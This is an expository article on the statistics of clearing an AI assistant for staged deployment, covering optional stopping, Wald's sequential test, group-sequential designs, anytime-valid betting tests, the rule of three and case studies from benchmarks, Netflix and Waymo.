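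Suppose a Bayesian knows that an assistant caused one harm in 47,400 sessions, but not that there was an earlier check. The Bayesian calculates that this record is 7 times as probable for a good assistant as for a borderline one. The ratio of good to borderline assistants among those cleared at that point is also 7 to 1, so the earlier check has not distorted the answer. The Bayesian calculation also shows that the four passes differ greatly in how strongly they favor a good assistant, although the 95% bound treats them alike. Three harms in 77,500 sessions are about as probable at a rate of 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 100,000, so an assistant with that record is about as likely to be borderline as good if the two kinds were equally common to begin with.

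### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Armitage raised the main objection in a 1959 debate with Savage, recorded in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). If an investigator deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He also asked whether a determined investigator could not carry on until a Bayesian, too, had rejected a true hypothesis.

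Savage said no, and described an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An enthusiast for "mostly red" draws balls, putting each one back, until the evidence favours that possibility by more than 10 to 1. Each red ball multiplies the odds by three and each black one divides them by three, so the enthusiast needs to draw three more reds than blacks. If the urn is really mostly black, the chance of this ever happening is 1 in 27.

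The general result is Kerridge's bound, from a 1963 paper. If the true hypothesis specifies a single rate, the chance that the evidence will ever favour a given false rival by k to 1 is at most 1 in k, however often one looks. Savage's urn shows why. When it is mostly black, a draw triples the odds in favour of the false hypothesis a quarter of the time and cuts them to a third the rest of the time, so on average it multiplies them by one. Odds that start at 1 and never rise on average have at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10. A developer that cleared an assistant only when the evidence favoured "good" over "borderline" by 20 to 1 would therefore clear a borderline one at most 5% of the time, even with unlimited checks.

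Sanborn and Hills point out that the bound can fail if neither hypothesis is true. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to test whether it lands heads 75% or 25% of the time can get strong evidence for either hypothesis by waiting. The bound can also fail when the true hypothesis covers many possible values, as "the harm rate is above the tolerance" does, because it then holds only on average over the prior. Savage conceded to Armitage that if the true value lay only very slightly on the wrong side of zero, a determined investigator was almost sure to succeed. This did not trouble him, because the Bayesian in his example had been confident from the start that the value was not so close to zero.

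That answer is less reassuring for clearance. Suppose a Bayesian developer uses a flat prior, which treats all harm rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and clears the assistant once the probability that its harm rate exceeds the tolerance drops to 5%. The clearance points are then the same as before, at 30,000, 47,400, 63,000 and 77,500 sessions, and so are the error rates for a borderline assistant, which are 10.8% after four checks and higher after more. Averaged over the prior, false clearance is extremely rare, but only because the prior puts 99% of its probability on assistants that cause serious harm in more than one session in a hundred. Real developers do not submit such systems for clearance. They improve a system until it seems to pass, which is likely to leave many systems close to the tolerance.

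### When the prior fails to protect

Most people who use a flat prior choose it for convenience and don't believe it. It implies that the assistant had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being within its tolerance before anyone tested it. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, De Heide and Grünwald (2017) think that whether optional stopping is harmless depends on whether people believe their prior or use it for convenience. They asked several Bayesians who use a standard prior for coin tosses whether they would accept a bet that this prior makes favourable, and most said no.

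In one of their simulations, they tested whether a new fertiliser changes the height of wheat, stopping when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. When they drew the fertiliser's true effect at random from the prior, the stated odds were accurate despite the optional stopping. They then fixed the effect at a plausible value, making the wheat 130 centimetres tall instead of 100. The stated odds were now only slightly off when the sample size was chosen in advance, but considerably too high whenever optional stopping had ended sampling early. Some standard priors also depend on the planned sample size, so a researcher who might stop at any time does not know which prior to use.

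De Heide and Grünwald accept that a Bayesian whose prior expresses real beliefs can ignore the stopping rule. They add that even this Bayesian should try other reasonable priors, and that optional stopping makes the answer more sensitive to the choice of prior.

Frequentists judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many uses. Berger and Wolpert find it strange that, on this view, the meaning of hard data should depend on the experimenter's private intentions. If the experimenter died without recording the stopping rule, someone would have to guess it. They also suggest that a frequentist would have to count against an honest result what the researcher might have done had it been disappointing. The philosopher Deborah Mayo replies on her blog, Error Statistics (2025), that only the procedure the researcher actually followed counts. If a trial had a fixed size of 100 and ended with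 a p-value of 0.02, the result stands, whatever the researcher might have been tempted to do after a worse one. This answers the second objection, but an outsider still needs a reliable account of the procedure.

### What each side would advise

Suppose a developer reports one serious harm in 47,400 sessions and asks whether it may clear the assistant. A frequentist would ask whether the developer had also checked at 30,000 sessions and would have stopped there if the result had been good. If so, the risk of clearing a borderline assistant by 47,400 sessions was 7.6% rather than 5%. The frequentist would also ask how many earlier versions had failed, whether the developer had dropped any weeks, and how many measures it had tried. Next time, the developer would be advised to settle all this in writing beforehand or use a test designed for repeated checks.

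A Bayesian would not mind the earlier check, but would ask what the developer believed before the trial and whether it would bet on that belief. If good and borderline assistants had seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that this assistant is good, given the record, is about 88%. A Bayesian who wanted 95% would still wait, even though the 95% confidence bound has fallen below the tolerance. The Bayesian would also object to discarding a week as firmly as the frequentist, because the likelihood principle permits stopping early but still requires all the data.

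Frequentists and Bayesians disagree less about how to design a rule for future decisions than about how to interpret results already collected. Fletcher notes that both accept the importance of reliability when designing an experiment, and writing a clearance rule is a form of experimental design. The frequentist demand is stronger here, because limiting false clearance at every harm rate above the tolerance protects people who don't share the developer's prior. If staff have looked at the results whenever they liked without recording it, nobody can calculate the error rate of the one-time bound. A better guide is then a Bayesian analysis under several openly stated priors, including one that gives real weight to harm rates near the tolerance.

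## Which tests allow an early decision without that error?

A test can allow repeated looks at the data if its limit on false clearance covers all the looks together. Wald's test does this by comparing how well two specific harm rates fit the data after every session. Group-sequential designs, from clinical trials, allow a few planned looks. Anytime-valid tests keep their stated error rate however often one checks and whenever one stops.

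### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published his test in 1945, for use in quality control. Suppose the makers of the invented assistant will accept a 1% chance of clearing a borderline assistant, which causes serious harm in 1 in 10,000 sessions, and a 10% chance of holding back a good one, which does so in 1 in 100,000. After n sessions with k harms, they calculate how many times more probable that record is for a good assistant than for a borderline one:

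ratio = (0.99999 / 0.9999)^(n − k) × (0.00001 / 0.0001)^k

They clear the assistant once the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10) / 0.01, which is 90. They hold it back once the ratio falls to 0.10 / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.1. In between, they keep collecting sessions.

The figure of 90 comes from the two error rates. Every record that leads to clearance is 90 times as likely for a good assistant as for a borderline one, so if good assistants pass 90% of the time, borderline ones can pass only 1% of the time. The same argument in reverse gives the lower threshold.

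Each harm-free session multiplies the ratio by 0.99999 / 0.9999, or about 1.00009, which adds 0.00009 to its natural logarithm. With no harms, the ratio therefore reaches 90 after ln 90 / 0.00009, or about 50,000 sessions. Each harm divides the ratio by ten, and it takes another ln 10 / 0.00009, or about 25,600, harm-free sessions to make up for it.

| Serious harms so far | Clear after | Hold back if the latest harm came before |
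|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 sessions | – |
| 1 | 75,600 | session 110 |
| 2 | 101,200 | session 25,700 |
| 3 | 126,700 | session 51,300 |

One harm in 47,400 sessions was enough for the one-time 95% bound, but it gives a ratio of only 7 here, so the makers would keep testing.

Wald's thresholds are approximate. A single harm often lowers the ratio to well below 0.1, and across all possible sequences the test holds back about 4% of good assistants and clears 1.07% of borderline ones. Makers who want to stay strictly within 1% can raise the upper threshold to 100, which takes about 51,200 clean sessions to reach.

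The test takes about 63,000 sessions on average to reach a decision on a good assistant, and about 24,000 on a borderline one. A fixed-size test with similar error rates would always need 84,000 sessions and would allow at most two harms. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average at either of the two harm rates.

That result doesn't cover harm rates in between. An assistant that causes harm in 1 in 20,000 sessions is well within the tolerance, but the test needs 25,600 harm-free sessions to offset each harm, so Wald's test would hold the assistant back about 77% of the time. The makers' 10% limit on needless delay applies only to assistants as good as they had hoped for.

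### Group-sequential designs

In a clinical trial, a monitoring committee might meet only four or five times, so there is no need to allow for a decision after every patient. At each meeting the statistician calculates Z, the estimated benefit divided by its standard error. In a trial with a single analysis, a Z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that trials with several looks use one higher boundary throughout. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 a boundary that starts very high and falls. With K planned looks, the boundaries at look k are

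Pocock: Z = c

O'Brien–Fleming: Z = c′ × √(K / k)

where c and c′ are chosen to make the total false-positive rate 5%. For five looks, c is 2.41 and c′ is 2.04:

| Look | Pocock boundary (p-value required) | O'Brien–Fleming boundary (p-value required) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 4.56 (0.0005%) |
| 2 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 3.23 (0.13%) |
| 3 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.63 (0.8%) |
| 4 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.28 (2.3%) |
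| 5 | 2.41 (1.6%) | 2.04 (4.1%) |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early than O'Brien and Fleming's, which allows an early stop only for an overwhelming result but leaves the final analysis almost as lenient as if there had been no earlier looks. McPherson's advice to require significance at the 1.07% level at each of ten looks follows Pocock's principle of using the same threshold every time.

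The makers of the assistant could correct their four checks this way by requiring a one-sided p-value of about 2.2% at each check instead of 5%. The total chance of clearing a borderline assistant would then fall from 10.8% to 5%. They would clear the assistant after 38,300 sessions with no harm, 57,300 with one, 74,000 with two or 89,600 with three. About 99% of good assistants would still pass by the last check.

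Committees do not always meet on schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed how to handle this with an error-spending function, which fixes how much of the permitted error the trial may have used up by the time a fraction t of the planned data is in. For a total one-sided error of 5%, two common choices are

Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718 t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(1.96 / √t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Halfway through, the first has spent 3.1 percentage points of the 5 and the second only 0.6. The statistician then sets each boundary so that the error used so far matches the function. The dates and number of looks can change, provided nobody changes them because of the results, but the function and the planned amount of data must be settled in advance.

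A trial that stops early for benefit tends to overstate the benefit, because only trials with unusually good results so far can cross the boundary. Suppose a treatment works well enough to give a trial a 90% chance of success, and the committee checks the results halfway and at the end, using O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. Halfway through, Z will average about 2.29, but stopping requires 2.80. Every trial that stops there overstates the benefit by at least 22%, and the average overstatement is about 50%. Although the decision that the treatment works can still be sound, since the boundary limits the chance of a false positive, the estimated benefit is too high, a bias known as the winner's curse. Likewise, an assistant that passes at 38,300 sessions has an observed harm rate of zero, which its makers shouldn't mistake for the true rate.

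### Testing by betting

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains anytime-valid tests as a gamble against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the assistant causes serious harm in at least 1 in 10,000 sessions. Before each session, a sceptic who doubts this can buy tickets at 1 dollar each. A ticket pays about 1.00009 dollars if the session passes without serious harm and 10 cents if it doesn't. At a harm rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the average payout is 1 dollar, so the bet is fair. At any higher rate, the sceptic loses money on average. The sceptic starts with 1 dollar and bets all the money they have on each session. If it grows a hundredfold, the assistant's harm rate is probably below 1 in 10,000.

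The sceptic's wealth is an example of an e-process. This is a running quantity that is never negative and whose expected value, if the null hypothesis is true, is at most 1 at whatever moment one decides to stop. Its value at a single moment is an e-value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 the inequality that turns wealth into a test:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the null hypothesis is true

By the same reasoning as for Savage's urn, wealth that starts at 1 dollar and never rises on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. A developer that clears an assistant only when the wealth reaches 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of clearing an unsafe one.

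These tickets multiply the sceptic's money by the factors in Wald's ratio. Betting on the likelihood ratio is the same as using Wald's test without a lower threshold (*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, 2026). This bet also makes the sceptic's money grow fastest if the assistant has the hoped-for harm rate. The guarantee covers every harm rate above the tolerance, whereas Kerridge's bound could fail when the null hypothesis included many rates.

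Unlike group-sequential designs, this test lets the developer add sessions after the planned budget runs out. If the sceptic has 40 dollars at that point, the developer can find more funding, run another 20,000 sessions and continue from 40 dollars. The sceptic may also change the bet between sessions based on earlier results, but must place each bet before seeing the outcome.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimation. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time at one sample size fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every moment. To build one, a statistician runs a separate bet against every possible value and keeps the values whose bets have not yet reached 20 dollars. After 30,000 clean sessions, the one-time upper bound on the assistant's rate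 of harm is 1 in 10,000, while a confidence sequence based on the bets above gives 1.1 in 10,000. After one harm in 47,400 sessions, the gap is wider, with a one-time bound of 1.0 in 10,000 and a confidence sequence bound of about 1.27 in 10,000.

### The cost in extra data

The table compares the number of sessions needed for clearance under the uncorrected rule, the corrected four-check rule and the betting test. The betting test clears the assistant at 20 dollars, which limits the chance of false clearance to 5%.

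| Serious harms | Uncorrected 95% bound, four checks | Corrected bound, four checks | Betting test, unlimited checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 38,300 | 33,300 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 57,300 | 58,900 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 74,000 | 84,400 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 89,600 | 110,000 |
| Borderline assistants cleared | 10.8% | 5% | 5% |

For a good assistant, the two valid tests need similar numbers of sessions, averaging 47,000 for the four checks and 45,000 for the betting test. The betting test does well here because its bet is based on exactly the right harm rate. If the true rate is 3 in 100,000, still well within the tolerance, the betting test takes about 143,000 sessions on average, whereas the four checks clear 77% of such assistants within 89,600 sessions. At 5 in 100,000, the betting test has only about an even chance of ever clearing the assistant.

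The sceptic can hedge by splitting the first dollar between several bets. With 50 cents on a rate of 1 in 100,000 and 50 cents on 5 in 100,000, a harm-free assistant is cleared at most 7,700 sessions later. An assistant with a rate of 5 in 100,000 would now be certain to pass eventually, though it might take 240,000 sessions.

Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, compared tests in simulated trials of two groups of patients, with 20 equally spaced looks at the data and a false-positive limit of 2.5%. A group-sequential test detected a real benefit 86.1% of the time, a betting test 72.3%, and a Bayesian rule 68.8%. The Bayesian rule detected the fewest because keeping its false positives within the limit required raising its probability threshold from 97.5% to about 99.8%. The group-sequential test's advantage depended on the schedule of looks, and the betting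 test did better under continuous monitoring. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) found a smaller gap in its simulations, where e-values rejected false hypotheses almost as often as Pocock's method.

A developer that knows when it will check the data and when it must stop should probably use a group-sequential design. Developers seldom know this in staged deployment, because incidents, competitors and changes of plan all prompt unscheduled checks. In that case, a test that stays valid no matter when the data are checked is worth the extra data it needs.

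### Sequential evaluation of AI models

Researchers have applied these methods to AI mostly to save money on benchmarks. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used Pocock's design on the records of 206 models that answer questions about images. They added examples in batches of 100 and stopped once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points, which saved 80% of the examples. They also compared 1,000 pairs of leading models. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed less than 40% of the benchmark, while pairs within 1.2 points typically needed all of it.

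The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs with 95% confidence, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. Some of that advantage comes from more data, since the sequential test could continue to the full 14,400 examples when a pair was close. Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for comparing so many pairs. Their simulation of a release decision is closer to clearance, because a new model replaces the old one only if it is at least 2 points better. The test used 63% of the examples on average to reach a verdict, including the verdict that such an improvement was unlikely.

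*CELEUS* (2026) builds a confidence sequence for a model's score on a large pool of questions. A smaller model first predicts the score on every question. The method then samples questions at random, favouring those where the prediction seems least reliable, and corrects for the uneven sampling. To narrow the interval to 5 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it needed 3,242 of 115,700 questions, while a standard betting method needed 8,144. Across three benchmarks it needed 54–62% fewer questions than the betting method, but a version without the smaller model still needed 37–46% fewer. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, adjusted its groups of questions as results came in. In a simulation it missed the true score 16.1% of the time, above its stated limit of 5%, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. The guarantee covers only the interval, because the single best estimate may be biased when stopping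 depends on the results.

Predictions can also come from the records of earlier models, which Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* to guess which questions a new model will get right. Their confidence sequences stay valid even if the guesses are bad, though they narrow more slowly. In tests on simulated sets of 500 questions, no way of choosing questions was always best. Picking them uniformly at random was often competitive, which is reassuring for a developer whose new system has no close predecessor.

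Reducing the number of trials matters most when each one takes a lot of work. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compares programs that control robots. In this field, a person has to reset the scene after every attempt, and studies often stop at 10 to 60 trials. Because the paper's test is tailored to a fixed maximum number of trials, it needed up to 40% fewer than earlier sequential methods.

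### Audits that search for failures

Auditors looking for faults often choose each question based on the previous answers. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, treat this search as a series of bets against the null hypothesis that the system reaches a required accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that the accuracy in some suspect group is 63%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.37 / 0.17, or about 2.2, and each right one by 0.63 / 0.83, or about 0.76. If the auditor starts with 1, four wrong answers in a row bring the total above 20, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

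Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate experiment with artificially degraded answers to science questions, an auditor given the location of the weakness in advance needed only 15 to 25 observations.

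Passing a system takes longer. Zhou and colleagues give the auditor a budget of questions in which to find a failure, and prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the budget runs out, because a clever auditor might find a failure with the next question. Wald's test can clear an assistant early only under the assumption that future sessions will resemble those already seen. A pass is also little evidence of safety if the auditor is weak. In the experiments, audits that followed a fixed plan often passed systems with real failures. Those passes were correct results for those audits, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof that the systems were sound.

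### Stopping when the estimate is precise

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It uses a Bayesian model to calculate a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability if the model's assumptions are right. By default, it stops testing once the 97% interval is narrower than a chosen width or further data have almost stopped narrowing it. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, it would have saved 57–97% of the runs and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests that evaluators first run optstop in the background, where it stops nothing but reports what it would have saved.

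Guaranteeing a narrow interval is a different aim from limiting false clearance. A narrow interval gives a fairly precise estimate of the score, but the score may still lie on the wrong side of a tolerance. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. He presents the guarantee as one about width, which may be enough for measuring what a model can do.

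A narrow interval is not enough to clear a system when the harm is rare. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so as not to miss rare successes. With the 0.05 target used in the trials, the actual width must then be less than 0.01. An interval from zero to just under 1 in 100 would meet that target, although its upper end is almost a hundred times the assistant's tolerance. A developer could set a much smaller target, but would still need a separate rule for clearance.

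### Netflix's software releases

Netflix uses anytime-valid tests in a process similar to staged deployment. Before releasing a new version of its application to everyone, the company runs a canary test, in which it gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares them with a control group on the existing version. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers used to apply one-time tests repeatedly to catch faults early, which produced too many false alarms.

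Their replacement uses confidence sequences for the whole distribution of a measurement, such as the delay between pressing play and seeing the film, because an average could hide a fault that makes a few users wait a very long time. The test stops and raises an alarm as soon as the new version is demonstrably worse. It accepts the new version once the upper bound on the difference falls below a tolerance the developers have chosen. In one case, it detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it detected a bug that prevented some devices from playing anything in about 11 seconds. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

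Lindon argued in *ERCIM News* in 2026 that anytime-valid methods suit canary tests better than group-sequential ones, because the data arrive continuously and every extra minute exposes users to any fault. AI developers could copy the random assignment and the two stopping rules. They could not expect to detect serious harms as quickly, because Netflix's measurements arrive in large numbers within seconds and evidence of serious harm would arrive more slowly. The comparison also shows only whether the new version is worse than the old one, so if the old assistant's rate of harm was already above the tolerance, an equally harmful successor would pass.

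### What the guarantee assumes

All these tests remain valid when a developer chooses when to stop, but not when it chooses which sessions to count, because dropping a bad week is like cancelling a bet after losing it. Each test also covers only one version of an assistant. A developer that expects to test ten versions and wants a total false-clearance risk of 1% could require the betting test to reach 1,000 dollars for each version, which would take about 76,800 clean sessions per version instead of 51,200.

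The harm rate during the test must also reflect the rate that matters for the decision. The proof of Ville's inequality requires an unacceptable assistant to have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm in each session, whatever has happened before. Evaluators can come close to meeting this condition on a benchmark by drawing questions at random, and Pilditch advises them to shuffle the order, but they can't control the order in which people start using a new product.

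In the earlier example, 95% of the assistant's early users are technical. It causes harm in about 0.3 of every 10,000 early sessions, and in 1.6 of every 10,000 once the wider public arrives. If the early mix of users lasts throughout the trial, Wald's test clears this assistant about 58% of the time, although its makers set the risk of false clearance at 1%. Late reports have a similar effect, because the test counts sessions with unreported harms as clean. If the makers have heard of only 15% of the harms so far, an assistant with twice the tolerated harm rate also appears to cause harm in 0.3 of every 10,000 sessions.

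## How much trouble-free use does it take to rule out a rare harm?

Even if early users are representative and every harm comes to light at once, a trial can be too short to reveal a rare harm. If an assistant's true harm rate is p, the chance that n sessions in a row pass without harm is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

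e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

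Car makers use the same formula. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the safety standard ISO 21448 sets the distance a car must drive without hazardous behaviour at −ln α divided by the tolerated rate, where α is the accepted risk of a false pass. If the car fails and engineers modify it, they must start a new test, because extending the old one would raise the risk of a false pass, as optional stopping does.

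For the invented assistant, 30,000 clean sessions give a bound of 1 in 10,000, exactly its tolerance. Rarer harms take proportionally longer to rule out:

| Rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed | Time in a trial with 10,000 sessions a day | Harms at that rate with 10 million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days | 10 a day |
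| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 82 years | 1 every 10 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 820 years | 1 every 100 days |

At full use, the assistant would complete 300 million sessions in a month. For the rarest harms, a wide release is therefore the only way to gather the evidence needed to justify one.

The rule assumes that sessions are independent. If 1,000 people each ask much the same thing 30 times, their 30,000 sessions may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent ones, and the bound is then closer to 3 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a way to calculate a more cautious confidence level when an assessor doubts that successive tests are independent. The bound also applies only to the average rate across all users, so the rate in one group could be much higher.

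*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the problem that adding several bounds together exaggerates the risk. Suppose a developer tracks ten kinds of serious harm and sees none of them in 30,000 sessions. Each kind has an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, and the ten bounds add up to 10 in 10,000. But the sessions were free of all ten kinds, so the upper bound for any of them occurring is also 1 in 10,000.

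### How large the next stage can be

If the makers follow 30,000 clean sessions with a stage of 300,000, an assistant whose rate of serious harm is at the upper bound would cause about 30 serious harms in the new stage. In general, a stage r times as large as the exposure so far could cause about 3r harms at that bound, whether the exposure so far is 30,000 sessions or 30 million.

| Size of next stage, relative to exposure so far | Expected harms in it at the upper bound | Stages needed to go from 30,000 sessions to 10 million in total |
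|---|---|---|
| One third | 1 | 21 |
| Equal | 3 | 9 |
| 3 times | 9 | 5 |
| 10 times | 30 | 3 |

A developer willing to accept about three serious harms before discovering that an assistant is bad could therefore double the total exposure at each stage. It can recalculate the bound after every stage without harms and skip the usual statistical correction for checking repeatedly, because a record with no harms at 60,000 sessions also had none at 30,000. The correction becomes necessary once the developer allows expansion to continue despite some harms.

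A developer that scales an assistant in stages will have to accept some harms in the later, larger ones. A good assistant, with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 sessions, would cause about three harms on average in a stage of 300,000 sessions and has only a 5% chance of causing none. If the developer required every large stage to be free of harm, it would reject nearly all good assistants. In later stages it needs a test of the harm rate, such as Wald's sequential test, in which enough harm-free sessions can outweigh a harm.

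The developer can also stop a stage early. If it stops at the third reported harm, an assistant at the bound of 1 harm in 10,000 sessions causes those three harms plus any that occur before the third report arrives. If reports arrive five days late, that adds about five harms at 10,000 sessions a day and about 50 at 100,000. So when reports are slow, the number of sessions per day can affect the number of harms more than the planned size of the stage does.

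### Systems that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their work on the subject was prompted by a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

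Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined two possible shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but these still require far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs, and fail independently, they will fail together once in 100 million runs. But confirming that figure by testing would take about 300 million runs, so the engineers would have to assume independence without confirming it.

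The same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most demanding requirements are often near or beyond the state of the art, usually because nobody can show that a system meets them rather than because nobody can build one that does.

Human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. According to Strigini (2021), this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles an hour, so assessors must also use what they knew before the road tests began.

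### What 271 million miles can resolve

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now nearly covered that distance. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, excluding freeways. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences.

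| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes, against those expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 against 1,024 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 against 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 against 58 |

All three reductions are statistically significant. Although three serious crashes is a small number, human drivers would have had about 58, so the reduction is at least 85% even after allowing for chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

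This distance is still too short to show a lower death rate than that of human drivers. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even no deaths would fall just short of ruling out the human rate with 95% confidence. With one death, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

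A record with no serious crashes is weaker evidence when the sample is small. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes, so zero is strong evidence. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, so a car no safer than a human driver would still have a 15% chance of having none.

The total also combines many versions of the software. Each new version starts with no miles, and if the fleet drove 5 million miles a week, that version would have to stay unchanged for more than a year to cover 275 million. Waymo therefore treats the mileage as a check on past decisions. It clears each release with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and also cites simulations. In reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced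 the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations like these can provide evidence with far fewer miles, but only if the simulated drivers behave as real ones would.

### Counting what the developer already knew

A developer rarely starts from complete ignorance, and Bayesian methods let it use what it knows. But a full prior, which gives a probability for every possible harm rate, is hard to state. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and will commit to nothing more. Many full priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

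Suppose the makers of the assistant have confidence θ that its harm rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ at exactly that rate, and the rest just above the tolerance, where a bad assistant is hardest to detect. After n clean sessions, the probability that the assistant is within its tolerance is at least

θ × 0.99999^n / (θ × 0.99999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.9999^n)

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean sessions needed for 95% confidence that it is within the tolerance |
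|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The result depends on whether the makers can justify their initial confidence. If they claim 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, they will stop after 8,300 sessions, when they should be only about 68% confident. For some software, engineers can cite formal checks of the design or a long record with similar products, but the makers of a new language model usually have much less evidence to cite.

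Some statisticians object to choosing the worst prior at all. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because deliberately pessimistic figures can backfire when used in later decisions. That is good advice for a developer making its own decision, but a cautious prior that both sides can accept is probably more useful when the developer has to persuade a sceptical outsider.

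Even a small doubt about a safety argument can account for nearly all of the risk. Strigini (2025) imagines an argument that puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall risk is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about 1 in 1,000. After 500 missions without an accident, the probability that the argument is flawed drops from 10% to about 0.07%, and the overall risk drops to about 7 in a million.

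*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this to staged deployment. The method assesses only how likely a system is to get through a limited period ahead without an accident, rather than trying to show at the outset that it is safe for its whole life. An accident-free period then supports a claim about a longer one.

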